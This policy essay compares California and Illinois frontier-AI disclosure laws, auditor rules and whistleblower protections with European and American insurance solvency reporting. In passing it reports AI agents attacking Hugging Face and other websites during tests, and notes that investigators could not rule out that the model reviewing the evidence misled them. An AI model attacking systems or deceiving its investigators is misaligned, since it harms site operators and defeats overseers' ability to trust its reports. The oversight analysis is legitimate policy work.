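Ordinary readers can't contest a redaction under SB 53. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. The attorney general could argue that a report with unnecessary redactions isn't the "compliant document" the law requires, but would need some reason to suspect the redactions were unnecessary before seeing the full text. European insurers, by contrast, need their supervisor's permission to leave out required information.

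The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes another EU route for checking AI developers, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts set up in June 2026. A third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel can also issue an alert about a concrete risk, which activates the Commission's powers to investigate. An outside researcher with a well-founded suspicion could try to persuade the panel to use these powers.

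The reason for a redaction can also expire. A jailbreak that was dangerous in March may no longer work in June, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to restore the missing passage, and after five years the developer may delete it. A better rule would set a review date for each redaction, when the developer would have to publish the text or explain why it still couldn't.

Some of the researchers who prefer risk reports to safety cases propose that the company publish a redaction policy in advance. The policy would allow it to redact only important intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information. The company would flag any redaction that hid something readers needed to judge the risk. An outside group with no financial ties to the company, whose members were publicly known, would read the full report and comment publicly on it.

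The outside group would have to say whether the redactions followed the policy and whether they removed important evidence. Both answers are necessary because the policy itself might allow a company to withhold important evidence. Suppose a company concludes in its report that the risk of sabotage is low but blacks out the paragraph on how much of the model's work it monitors. Without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a rival, the group could write that it had read the paragraph, that the coverage was much lower than a reader would assume, and that this weakened the conclusion.

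The proposal has drawbacks. Employees who expect outsiders to read their messages may stop writing down their worries, which would leave both the company and the group with less information. The group could also leak, although the proposal's supporters suspect it would be less likely to than the company's own staff. The supporters suggest that the group's members might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. This would make them more independent, but few qualified people would agree to it.

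### False statements and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The National Law Review reports that Illinois has adopted similar bans. In both states, a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

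Suppose a company states that its filters cover all its traffic, and later discovers, as Anthropic did, that they had been off on some platforms for almost a year. If the company honestly believed its statement, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to believe it without checking. Not checking might be easier to defend for a small start-up than for a company with hundreds of safety staff. The defence therefore gives large companies a reason to test their claims before publishing them, but also to make fewer claims.

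The word "misleading" also limits what a developer can redact. Suppose the developer in the invented chemistry test described earlier published the 3% score with safeguards but redacted the 55% score after a jailbreak. Its report would contain no false figure, but it would badly understate the risk. The developer could reply that it had marked the redaction, so readers knew something was missing. It isn't clear whether this defense would succeed, so a cautious developer would write "more than half" in place of the exact number.

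The attorney general has shown he is willing to sue a frontier developer. Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The suit is about the attacks, so it may not settle how a court would read the ban on misleading statements.

Employees can spot a false statement or an improper redaction more easily than the attorney general can, because they may have read the full text. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.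 Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. It also doesn't cover contractors, even though Anthropic's filters were off on contractors' platforms. In November, a state report recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees.

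### Following the framework and being safe

An outside auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, or whether what it did makes the model safe. A company might pass either audit and fail the other. The table shows how an auditor would approach the same promises in each kind of audit.

| Promise in the framework | Compliance auditor's question | Safety auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
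| Test each new model for help with biological weapons | Did the test take place before release? | Could the test have detected dangerous help? |
| Add stronger safeguards above a threshold | Did the company switch them on? | Would they stop a capable attacker? |
| Have senior managers review the risk | Did they approve the release, and when? | Did the evidence justify their decision? |
| Respond quickly to incidents | Did staff follow the procedure? | Would the company notice a serious incident at all? |

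A compliance audit is easier to do well than a safety audit, because the auditor can check records against a written promise, whereas a safety audit needs expert judgement on questions that experts still dispute.

Illinois requires only a compliance audit, every year from 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post the summary and the redacted copy, and send both to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. A company that doesn't get an audit faces the same penalties as one that doesn't publish its framework.

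According to the National Law Review, Illinois officials receive the same redacted copy as the public. If so, they'd have to ask for the full report to learn what the company removed. The law would work better if the auditor, who has seen the evidence, had to approve each redaction or record an objection to it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to a safety audit because its licensed assessors would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. Their approval still wouldn't establish that a particular model was safe, since a test can go wrong even under a good framework.

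*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Publishing the level would let readers see how thorough an outside assessment had been.

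The paper also recommends that audits cover the whole organisation. Anthropic's missing filters are a good argument for this. An auditor who tested only the model and its classifiers would have found them working, because the fault was in the settings of platforms that outside contractors used.

### California's rules for auditors

In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify" because California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. They also say that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. SB 53 took effect without one, and the state has only started to build it.

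On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. The state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by January 2028 (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, which reproduces the text). The criteria must cover an organisation's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. An organisation may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

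Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence. It may redact this report on nearly the same grounds as a developer, and it must likewise explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish what the organisation found about a model.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because SB 813 makes it "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from its model. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That also gives developers a reason to choose a lenient auditor, unless courts look closely at the quality of the audit.

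The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits in California. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. Auditors must describe the limits of their report and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, twice as long as a developer must keep the text it redacts.

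The auditor gives the report to the company, and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty to publish it. The digest also shows that an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so an auditor could start work at the company soon after approving its controls.

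BSA, a software trade association, opposed setting up this system so early. It warned that the system could favour particular methods and benchmarks prematurely, and said lawmakers should first decide where independent verification is needed. The warning is a strong argument against prescribing safety tests, which can become obsolete within a year. It is a weaker argument against compliance audits, because checking whether a company ran a test it had promised doesn't require a settled science of evaluation.

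### Who pays the auditors

METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web reports that the work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR needed an AI model to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

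METR was open about these weaknesses, and without OpenAI's help it might have found out much less. But an investigator that depends on a company for money, access and tools has reason not to offend it. A METR staff member, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. SB 813's payment rule doesn't remove this pressure, because an auditor paid the same fee whatever it concludes still wants the next contract.

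The field is also small. The Carnegie report discloses that, since finishing work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, and a ban on all past and future ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who understand it best. Public funding and auditor selection outside the company's control would probably do more good.

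### Evaluators inside the companies

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests, the heads of leading companies committed to evaluations by independent auditors. Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

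On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would break a public promise without breaking the law.

An evaluator who works inside a company can watch a model during training, long before anyone writes a transparency report, and can see uses that never reach customers. Whether the public learns any of this depends on the contract. When METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information. A company can therefore give an evaluator good access and still control what everyone else hears. The promises would be worth much more if the companies published the terms, including who can dismiss the evaluators and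 what the evaluators may say afterwards.

California may make some of this compulsory. In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked for advice on embedding verification organisations in frontier companies and having them verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). He also brought forward the deadline for SB 813's criteria to May 2027. In February, Senator Wiener had predicted that audit requirements might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

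The resulting state report, published in November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards. Licensed organisations would turn these into tests and assess models continuously. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise, and the report suggests considering whether officials should assign the auditors. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the organisations would also give regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature would have to pass a law before any of this could take effect.

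This plan would fix the worst flaw in SB 53's redaction rule, because someone outside the company would routinely see what its public documents leave out. It would also make an outside safety check compulsory in California for the first time. But regulators would benefit most. To help the public too, the legislature could require each verification organisation to publish a short statement with every redacted report, saying whether the missing passages would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk.

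## How insurers report their capital and solvency, and what corresponds in AI

An insurer collects premiums now and promises to pay claims later, sometimes decades later. If it underestimates those claims, or its investments lose value, it may be unable to pay. European law therefore requires insurers to calculate how large a loss they should be able to survive. They publish the result every year and give their supervisor a fuller account in confidence. Frontier AI developers in California and the EU now face a similar split between public and confidential reports, but they have no equivalent figure to report.

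### How much capital an insurer needs

A hypothetical insurer has €1,000 million of assets and estimates that it will pay €820 million in claims on its policies. The remaining €180 million is its capital. If a storm leads to €100 million of unexpected claims, the insurer can pay them all and still have €80 million of capital. If the unexpected claims reach €200 million, the owners lose the whole €180 million and the policyholders are €20 million short.

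The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), better known as Solvency II, defines how much capital is enough in terms of probability. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the amount an insurer needs to survive a year's losses with 99.5% confidence. If the calculation is right, a company that holds exactly this much has a 1 in 200 chance of losing all of it within a year. The solvency ratio is the insurer's eligible capital divided by the SCR. If the SCR in this example is €120 million, and all the capital is eligible, the ratio is:

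180 ÷ 120 = 150%

A lower Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) uses 85% confidence and must normally fall between 25% and 45% of the SCR, here €30 million to €54 million. An insurer that falls below the SCR must produce a recovery plan. One that falls below the MCR and can't quickly get back above it can lose its licence.

Insurers can calculate the SCR with a standard formula set by law. The formula estimates a severe loss for each kind of risk, then combines the losses on the assumption that they won't all happen in the same year. Suppose a very bad year in the markets would cost the insurer €96 million, and a very bad year for claims would cost €72 million. Together that is €168 million. But if the two losses were unrelated, the combined requirement would be the square root of the sum of their squares:

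√(96² + 72²) = 120

If the losses had a correlation of 0.25, a mild tendency to occur together, the requirement would rise to about €134 million and the solvency ratio would fall to 135%. If they always occurred together, the ratio would be 107%. The company has the same assets and policies in all three cases, so an outsider needs to know the assumed correlation to interpret the ratio.

The ratio also depends on the estimate of future claims. If those claims cost 5% more than the insurer estimates, its capital is €139 million and its ratio is 116%.

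The probability of ruin at a ratio of 150% depends on how the insurer's losses are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, the chance of a loss that wiped out all €180 million would be about 1 in 18,000 a year. Catastrophe losses tend to have a heavier tail, so extreme losses are more likely than the bell curve implies. With one such tail, the chance would be 1 in 450 a year.

### What a European insurer publishes

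Insurers publish this information in an annual Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR). EIOPA's *Report on solvency and financial condition*, a page in the online rulebook of the EU's insurance authority, gives the five subjects it must cover:

- the insurer's business and performance;
- its system of governance, and whether that system suits the risks it takes;
- each category of risk, including how concentrated it is, what the insurer does to reduce it, and how sensitive the insurer is to it;
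- how the insurer values its assets and liabilities;
- its capital, including the amounts of the SCR and MCR.

Insurers must also publish several standard tables, according to the Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor (DNB, 2023). Readers can therefore find the same figure in the same place in every company's report. The first reports, covering 2016, appeared in 2017.

The most useful requirements for a sceptical reader concern the assumptions behind the figures. Some life insurers hold bonds that pay out when their pension payments fall due. These insurers may use a "matching adjustment", which lowers the value they place today on those future payments. They must also publish their financial position without the adjustment, so a reader who distrusts it can use those figures instead. If the invented insurer's €820 million of liabilities would be €850 million without the adjustment,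 its capital would be €150 million, and its ratio would fall to 125% even if the SCR stayed the same.

An insurer can also replace the standard formula with its own internal model, if the supervisor approves. It must then publish enough for readers to understand the main differences between the two methods' assumptions. If the supervisor thinks the calculated requirement is too low for a particular company, it can impose a "capital add-on". The SFCR must show this amount separately and briefly give the supervisor's reasons. Member states could let insurers leave out the separate figure during a transitional period that ended in 2020.

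Readers of an SFCR therefore sometimes learn that the supervisor disagreed with the insurer's figures. No US state law on frontier AI requires a developer to publish such a disagreement.

### When an insurer has to admit a breach

Under the rules on updates in EIOPA's rulebook, an insurer that falls below its capital requirement can sometimes delay announcing it, depending on how serious the breach is and whether the insurer has a realistic plan to repair it.

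When an insurer discovers a significant breach of its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), it has two months to give its supervisor a realistic recovery plan. If it doesn't, the supervisor must make the insurer immediately publish the size of the breach, its cause and consequences, and any remedy. If the insurer does produce a realistic plan, it has to publish only if the breach is still unresolved six months after discovery. For a breach of the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR), these periods are one month and three months, and the insurer must publish sooner if the supervisor decides it won't be able to produce a realistic plan.

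The delay is sensible because an early announcement might prompt so many customers to cash in their policies that a company that could have recovered would fail. But it also means that someone could buy a policy in June without knowing about the breach. The annual report, which comes later, must disclose any breach of the MCR and any significant breach of the SCR during the year, even if the insurer has since resolved it.

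AI companies have no equivalent duty to publish safeguard failures they have already fixed. Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off on contractors' platforms for almost a year, but on a plain reading SB 53 didn't require the disclosure. A law modelled on the insurance rule could give developers time to fix a weakness before disclosing it, then require them to describe the failure in their next report even if no one was harmed.

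### Omissions need permission

A European insurer must get its supervisor's agreement before leaving required information out of its SFCR. ACPR, the French supervisor, explains that it can agree only if publication would give competitors a significant undue advantage or if the insurer owes secrecy to policyholders or others. The insurer must then state in the report that it has left something out and explain why.

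ACPR, the French insurance supervisor, does not let an insurer omit the structure of its capital, the amounts of its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) and Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR), or a serious breach of either requirement. An insurer therefore can't hide a poor solvency ratio by arguing that competitors would exploit it.

AI developers would need another ground for omitting information, because details of a safeguard or a dangerous experiment could help an attacker. But a law could still list facts that a developer may never omit. The best candidates are facts that are important to readers but would give attackers very little help, such as which model was tested, whether it crossed a threshold, and whether a safeguard failed during the year.

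### What only the supervisor reads

Insurers also write a confidential Regular Supervisory Report (RSR). DNB explains that the RSR's narrative has the same structure as the SFCR but includes material too detailed or confidential to publish. The supervisor can therefore compare the two section by section.

EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026) shows the difference under particular headings. The revised guidelines apply from 30 January 2027, and the table combines them with the main rules on public disclosure.

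| Subject | In the public SFCR | Added in the confidential RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Related companies | Those that are material | All of them, plus branches |
| Estimated cost of claims | Bases and methods of valuation | Detailed assumptions, significant faults in the data, and recommended improvements |
| Capital | Structure, amount and quality | Details of payments to shareholders |
| Reducing risk | A description, including any special companies that take on the insurer's risks | How well the measures worked, and how they affected underwriting results |

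The faults in the data are particularly important. An insurer may publish a reasonable account of how it estimates claims while telling only the supervisor that some of the records behind the estimate are incomplete. The insurer has understandable reasons for not publishing this, but readers of the public report might trust the estimate too much.

The guidelines also require any reference in the RSR to another document to lead to the relevant information, not just to the document. The document must be public or have been reported to the supervisor. The insurer's governing body must approve the RSR before the company submits it. The rule on references would be useful in AI, where a developer can respond to a difficult question in a system card by citing a long safety framework.

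Insurers must also carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) and report the results to their supervisor. In the ORSA, a company considers how much capital it needs for its business plans and risks, whether it will continue to meet the legal requirements, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the SCR. For example, an insurer with most of its customers in one river valley should explain why a formula designed for an average insurer might underestimate its flood losses.

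Regulators use the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) for risks that are hard to put into the capital formula. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which reforms Solvency II, acknowledges that climate change and some other risks are hard to quantify or take longer than a year to emerge. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will have to analyse long-term scenarios, unless they are small and have simple businesses. Larger American insurers also file ORSA summaries with state regulators, who keep them confidential.

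The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is the closest thing in insurance to an AI developer's safety case or risk report. Companies write both documents themselves, and both leave room for judgement about risks the company can't measure well. Insurance supervisors can compare the ORSA with a required capital calculation and years of standard tables, but an AI regulator would often have little to check a safety case against.

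### The reforms that apply from 2027

The EU adopted the reforming directive on 27 November 2024 and published it on 8 January 2025. Member states must apply its new rules from 30 January 2027, when EIOPA's guidelines also start to apply.

The SFCR will then have two parts. The first is for policyholders and covers the main facts about the insurer's business, performance, capital and risks, and should contain only what an average policyholder is likely to find relevant to a decision. The second is for market professionals and includes details such as the effect of removing the matching adjustment. EIOPA's guidelines arrange the second part under four headings instead of the previous five, combining capital management with risk profile.

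A similar split would help readers of AI reports. An outside researcher needs the confidence interval for each virology test, but someone deciding whether to let a chatbot read company files doesn't. However, the author of the short version has to decide what ordinary readers care about. A policyholder might well want to know that their insurer depended heavily on a matching adjustment, but would have to look for this in the part written for professionals.

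The reform also requires an outside audit of at least the balance sheet in the SFCR. Small, simple insurers and "captives", which insure only their own corporate group, are exempt, and countries that already require wider audits can keep them. In the invented example, a minimum audit would check whether the insurer really has €180 million of capital, but leave the supervisor to check whether €120 million is the right requirement. A compliance audit of an AI developer has a similar limit.

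The rules had also become cumbersome. According to the final report on its guidelines, EIOPA cut them from 39 to 22, mostly because the law already covered what the others required. It said it did not intend to lower its expectations. *Final report on supervisory reporting and public disclosure requirements under Solvency II* (2026) describes EIOPA's separate revision of the reporting standards, which supports a European Commission effort to reduce reporting burdens by at least 25%. AI legislators should expect their reporting rules to become cumbersome too, because every serious incident will give them a reason to require another item.

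### The American ratio, and the rule against advertising it

American states regulate insurers separately but cooperate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws for them to adopt. Before the 1990s, most states required insurers to hold a fixed minimum amount of capital. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble* (2026), an official introduction to the current system, explains that these minimums varied widely between states and took too little account of an insurer's size and risks. The NAIC adopted a risk-based formula for life insurers in 1992 and later added formulas for property and health insurers.

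Under the American system, the calculated amount is called risk-based capital (RBC). The formula adds up charges for various risks, with a reduction because they are unlikely to occur together. Half the result is the "authorized control level". If an insurer's charges come to $120 million, its authorized control level is $60 million. If it has $180 million of capital, its RBC ratio is:

180 ÷ 60 = 300%

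Dividing by the full $120 million would give 150% for the same company. Some people quote the ratio that way, so a reader needs to check the denominator. Even then, an American 150% isn't equivalent to a European 150%, because the two systems value assets and calculate risks differently.

NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital (RBC) for Insurers Model Act* (2012) is the template for state laws on the subject. The law firm Sutherland Asbill & Brennan's *Supplemental Comments on Proposed Revisions to Forms S-3 and F-3* (2011) reproduces the 2007 version, which prescribes four levels of intervention. The dollar amounts below are for the same example.

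| Level | Ratio | Capital | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | 200% | $120 million | The insurer submits a recovery plan |
| Regulatory action | 150% | $90 million | The regulator also examines the insurer and orders corrections |
| Authorized control | 100% | $60 million | The regulator may take control |
| Mandatory control | 70% | $42 million | The regulator generally must take control |

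The recovery plan is due within 45 days. It must explain the problem, propose remedies, and forecast the insurer's finances for the current year and at least the next four, with and without those remedies. It must also identify the most important assumptions behind the forecast and show how much the forecast depends on them. A life insurer with a ratio below 250%, or a property insurer with a ratio below 300%, may also have to submit a plan if its finances are deteriorating.

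Two details of the model act would be valuable in AI. If an insurer fails to file its RBC report on time without a satisfactory explanation, and doesn't correct this within ten days, the regulator treats the failure as a breach of the 150% level, so an insurer can't avoid intervention by withholding the number. The regulator may also hire outside experts to examine a troubled insurer and charge the insurer for them. An AI regulator could fund safety audits the same way, so that developers paid the auditors without choosing them.

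The American rules on publication are very different from the European ones. RBC reports and recovery plans are confidential, except for information that belongs in the insurer's public annual statement. Justia's *2020 Arkansas Code* (2020), for example, justifies this secrecy on the grounds that the information could damage an insurer if competitors obtained it. But the annual statement includes the insurer's capital and its authorized control level, so anyone who knows where to look can calculate the ratio.

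Insurers have much less freedom to discuss their own RBC results. The model act has a section titled "Prohibition on Announcements", and NAIC's Preamble explains that the act prohibits insurers and their agents from using RBC results to compare competitors. Restrictions vary by state. Notes accompanying NAIC's draft revision say that the District of Columbia's law prohibits insurers from disclosing any of these figures, with limited exceptions.

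NAIC objects to rankings because the formula identifies weak companies and is much less informative about companies comfortably above the thresholds. An earlier wording of the Preamble said that an insurer with a ratio of 600% isn't necessarily stronger than one with 400%. Suppose two identical insurers each have $180 million in capital and a ratio of 300%, and one sets aside another $20 million for future claims as a precaution. If nothing else changes, its capital falls to $160 million and its ratio to 267%, so a customer who chose the insurer with the higher ratio would get the less cautious one.

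Regulators considered tightening the restrictions. *Risky Business* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, describes an April 2024 draft that specifically prohibited disclosing RBC levels in press releases, earnings releases and webcasts. The dispute continued in 2025, when more than 300 people joined a conference call about a proposal to limit publication, according to Hilton's *Regulators hear pushback on proposal to hide RBC data* (2025).

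The final text was more permissive. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026) reports that the final text omits some of the earlier language discouraging publication. Insurers may disclose RBC information to policyholders, investors and others where state law allows, and should explain the figures' purpose and limits. NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) records a unanimous vote for the revised Preamble. ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators Save Annuity Buyer Access to Issuer Risk-Based Capital Scores* (2026) presents the outcome favorably in its headline but notes that some states still limit what insurers can say.

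NAIC is right that a high ratio is easy to misread, but requiring an explanation beside the figure is better than banning publicity. The numbers needed to calculate the ratio are already public, so professional analysts can work it out under a ban, while most customers won't know that they can too. Even requiring an explanation can be difficult. According to the notes on the draft, regulators discussed but postponed deciding whether an insurer that merely reports a ratio of 440%, and its distance from the level that triggers intervention, should follow the same rules as one that calls the ratio "significantly above" its own target of 400%.

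### What corresponds in AI

| In insurance | Nearest counterpart in AI | How well it corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| Required capital | Safeguards required above a capability threshold | Poorly: safeguards try to prevent harm, while capital pays for it |
| Solvency ratio | None | AI has no common unit for either half of the ratio |
| Standard formula | Shared benchmarks and reporting standards such as STREAM | Partly: developers can report tests in the same format, but no formula turns the results into a level of risk |
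| Internal model | A developer's own evaluations and risk estimates | Fairly well, but developers needn't get a regulator's approval for their methods or compare them with a standard calculation |
| Action levels | Thresholds in a frontier AI framework | Partly: the developer chooses both the levels and the response |
| Breach notice | Incident reports to officials | Partly: no fixed deadline forces a developer to tell the public if the problem continues |
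| Paired reports | The EU's Model Report and its public summary | Fairly well, except that developers publish the summary only where necessary |
| Permission to omit | Redaction with reasons under SB 53 | Poorly: the developer decides what to remove |
| Own Risk and Solvency Assessment | A safety case or risk report | Well in purpose, but no American state requires a full one |
| Audit of the balance sheet | Illinois's compliance audit, from 2028 | Partly: both leave open whether the protection is sufficient |

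An insurer's supervisor automatically receives a fuller version of the report the public reads, and can ask why a warning in one is missing from the other. The American AI laws don't really create such paired reports. California's confidential summaries cover internal use, not released models, so the state doesn't automatically receive a fuller version of what the public reads.

AI developers could adopt this arrangement without needing an equivalent of the capital ratio. The public and regulator's versions of a risk report could both use the table of contents proposed earlier for the public one. In the safeguards section, the public might see that a jailbreak worked in 8% of attempts after two days of expert effort. The regulator would see the same figure, along with the jailbreak and a list of the requests it unlocked. If the developer left the 8% out of the public version, the regulator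 would quickly notice.

Under the reform of Solvency II, insurers that use an internal model will have to report regularly to supervisors how much capital the standard formula would have required. This lets supervisors compare insurers that use different methods and see whether an insurer's own model is producing unusually low requirements. Similarly, an AI regulator could let developers design their own evaluations but also require them to run a small common set of tests. The regulator would have to replace the tests often and keep many of the questions secret.

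### Why AI has no solvency ratio

An insurer can express its losses from storms, car crashes and falling share prices in euros and combine them. AI developers report different risks in different units, such as the percentage of virology questions a model answers correctly, the number of network attacks it completes, or how long the tasks it can do would take a person. Nobody knows how to convert these units into one another, so the results can't be combined in the same way.

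A developer could try to express all its model's risks as expected deaths or dollars of damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum level of harm but gives no way to measure the probability of that harm. To estimate it, the developer would have to guess how many people want to cause a disaster, how much the model helps them, and how often the safeguards fail. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's formula, plausible changes to two estimates made the expected harm 40 times greater. A ratio calculated this way would look far more precise than the evidence justifies.

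Insurers also have a long history of losses to learn from. According to the NAIC, RBC requirements are often based on many years of data, though they also depend on expert judgement, sometimes significantly. Frontier AI has only a few years of data, and models change so quickly that experience with one may be of little use in assessing its successor.

A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is constant and each year is independent, it would take about 600 years without one to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance was no higher than the 0.5% used in Solvency II. At the same confidence level, four such years would rule out only annual chances above about 53%. Insurers don't have 600 years of reliable records either, but they can estimate rare losses by combining the experience of many companies and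 studying ordinary losses, which happen often.

AI developers could start collecting similar evidence from near misses. If every company reported how often its agents reached the internet without permission, or how often a monitor failed to catch a planted attack, researchers might eventually learn which small failures tend to come before larger ones. Companies currently count these events differently, and a company that looks harder will find more of them, so a developer that reports 100 incidents may be safer than one that reports five.

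Even with a common unit and plenty of data, AI would still have nothing that works like capital. When an unexpected storm destroys 1,000 houses, the insurer uses its capital to pay for rebuilding them. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the developer can compensate some of the victims' families but can't undo the harm. Most victims would probably not be the developer's customers.

A developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims of a disaster. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, an attack that killed 50 people would cost $500 million, which a large developer could probably pay. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Requiring developers to hold capital or liability insurance would not establish that a model was safe, but it could still be worthwhile, because it would help victims of smaller disasters and give owners and insurers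 a reason to insist on better precautions.

An AI safeguard can fail suddenly, unlike an insurer's capital, which falls only by the amount of each loss. An insurer with €180 million of capital that loses €10 million still has €170 million to meet the next loss. But once an attacker finds a jailbreak that works every time, a safeguard that had blocked 99% of dangerous requests may give almost no protection against that attacker or anyone else who learns the method.

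Adding a second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches what the first misses. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of requests get past both. If the same trick defeats both filters, 10% get through, as they would with one filter. Insurers face the same problem with the correlation between market and claims losses, where the wrong assumption could reduce a solvency ratio of 150% to 107%. Insurance law either prescribes an assumption about correlation or requires a supervisor to approve the insurer's own. A developer that relies on several safeguards should at least have to publish how often they failed together.

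## Does publication change what firms do?

Lawmakers who make a company publish its risks usually hope that it will then reduce them. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. People outside the company read the report.
2. They understand it well enough to tell a safer company from a more dangerous one.
3. They can respond in a way the company cares about.
4. The company reacts by becoming safer, and not just by looking safer.
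5. The benefit outweighs any harm that disclosure causes.

State laws have required AI developers to publish safety reports only since January 2026, so it's too early to measure the effect on their conduct. Most of the evidence is about insurers, banks, restaurants and hospitals.

### Why a safe company might publish without a law

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may disclose their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer scores 50, the average, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The other four then average 40, so the developer with 70 gains by publishing too. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, followed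 by the one with 30. Customers can then work out the last developer's score even if it stays silent.

This works only if developers lose little by publishing, customers can trust what they publish, and customers assume the worst about a developer that stays silent. Suppose publishing gave away secrets worth 25 points to each developer. The developers with 90 and 70 would still publish, but the one with 50 would gain only 20 points by publishing, so it would stay silent. Customers would then treat all three silent developers as 30, underrating the one with 50 and overrating another.

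AI meets these conditions poorly. A customer who sees no result from a sabotage test can't tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Developers also run different tests, so customers can't compare the results directly. This may partly explain why Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. Without setting any safety standard, a law can help by requiring every developer to state which tests on a fixed list it has run. Customers would then have much better grounds for suspecting developers that withheld a result.

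### Who reads the reports

Many European insurers complain that hardly anyone reads their solvency reports. One comment in EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) was that the reports averaged over 100 pages, cost millions of euros and were "not particularly used by the stakeholders". The German insurers' association (GDV) found in *Does the SFCR serve its purpose?* (2024) that average monthly downloads per company fell from 33 in 2017 to 9 in 2022, and no insurer reported any inquiries about the contents. Many of the 52 insurers in a Swiss survey, described in Forvis Mazars' *Public disclosure in the Swiss insurance market*, thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

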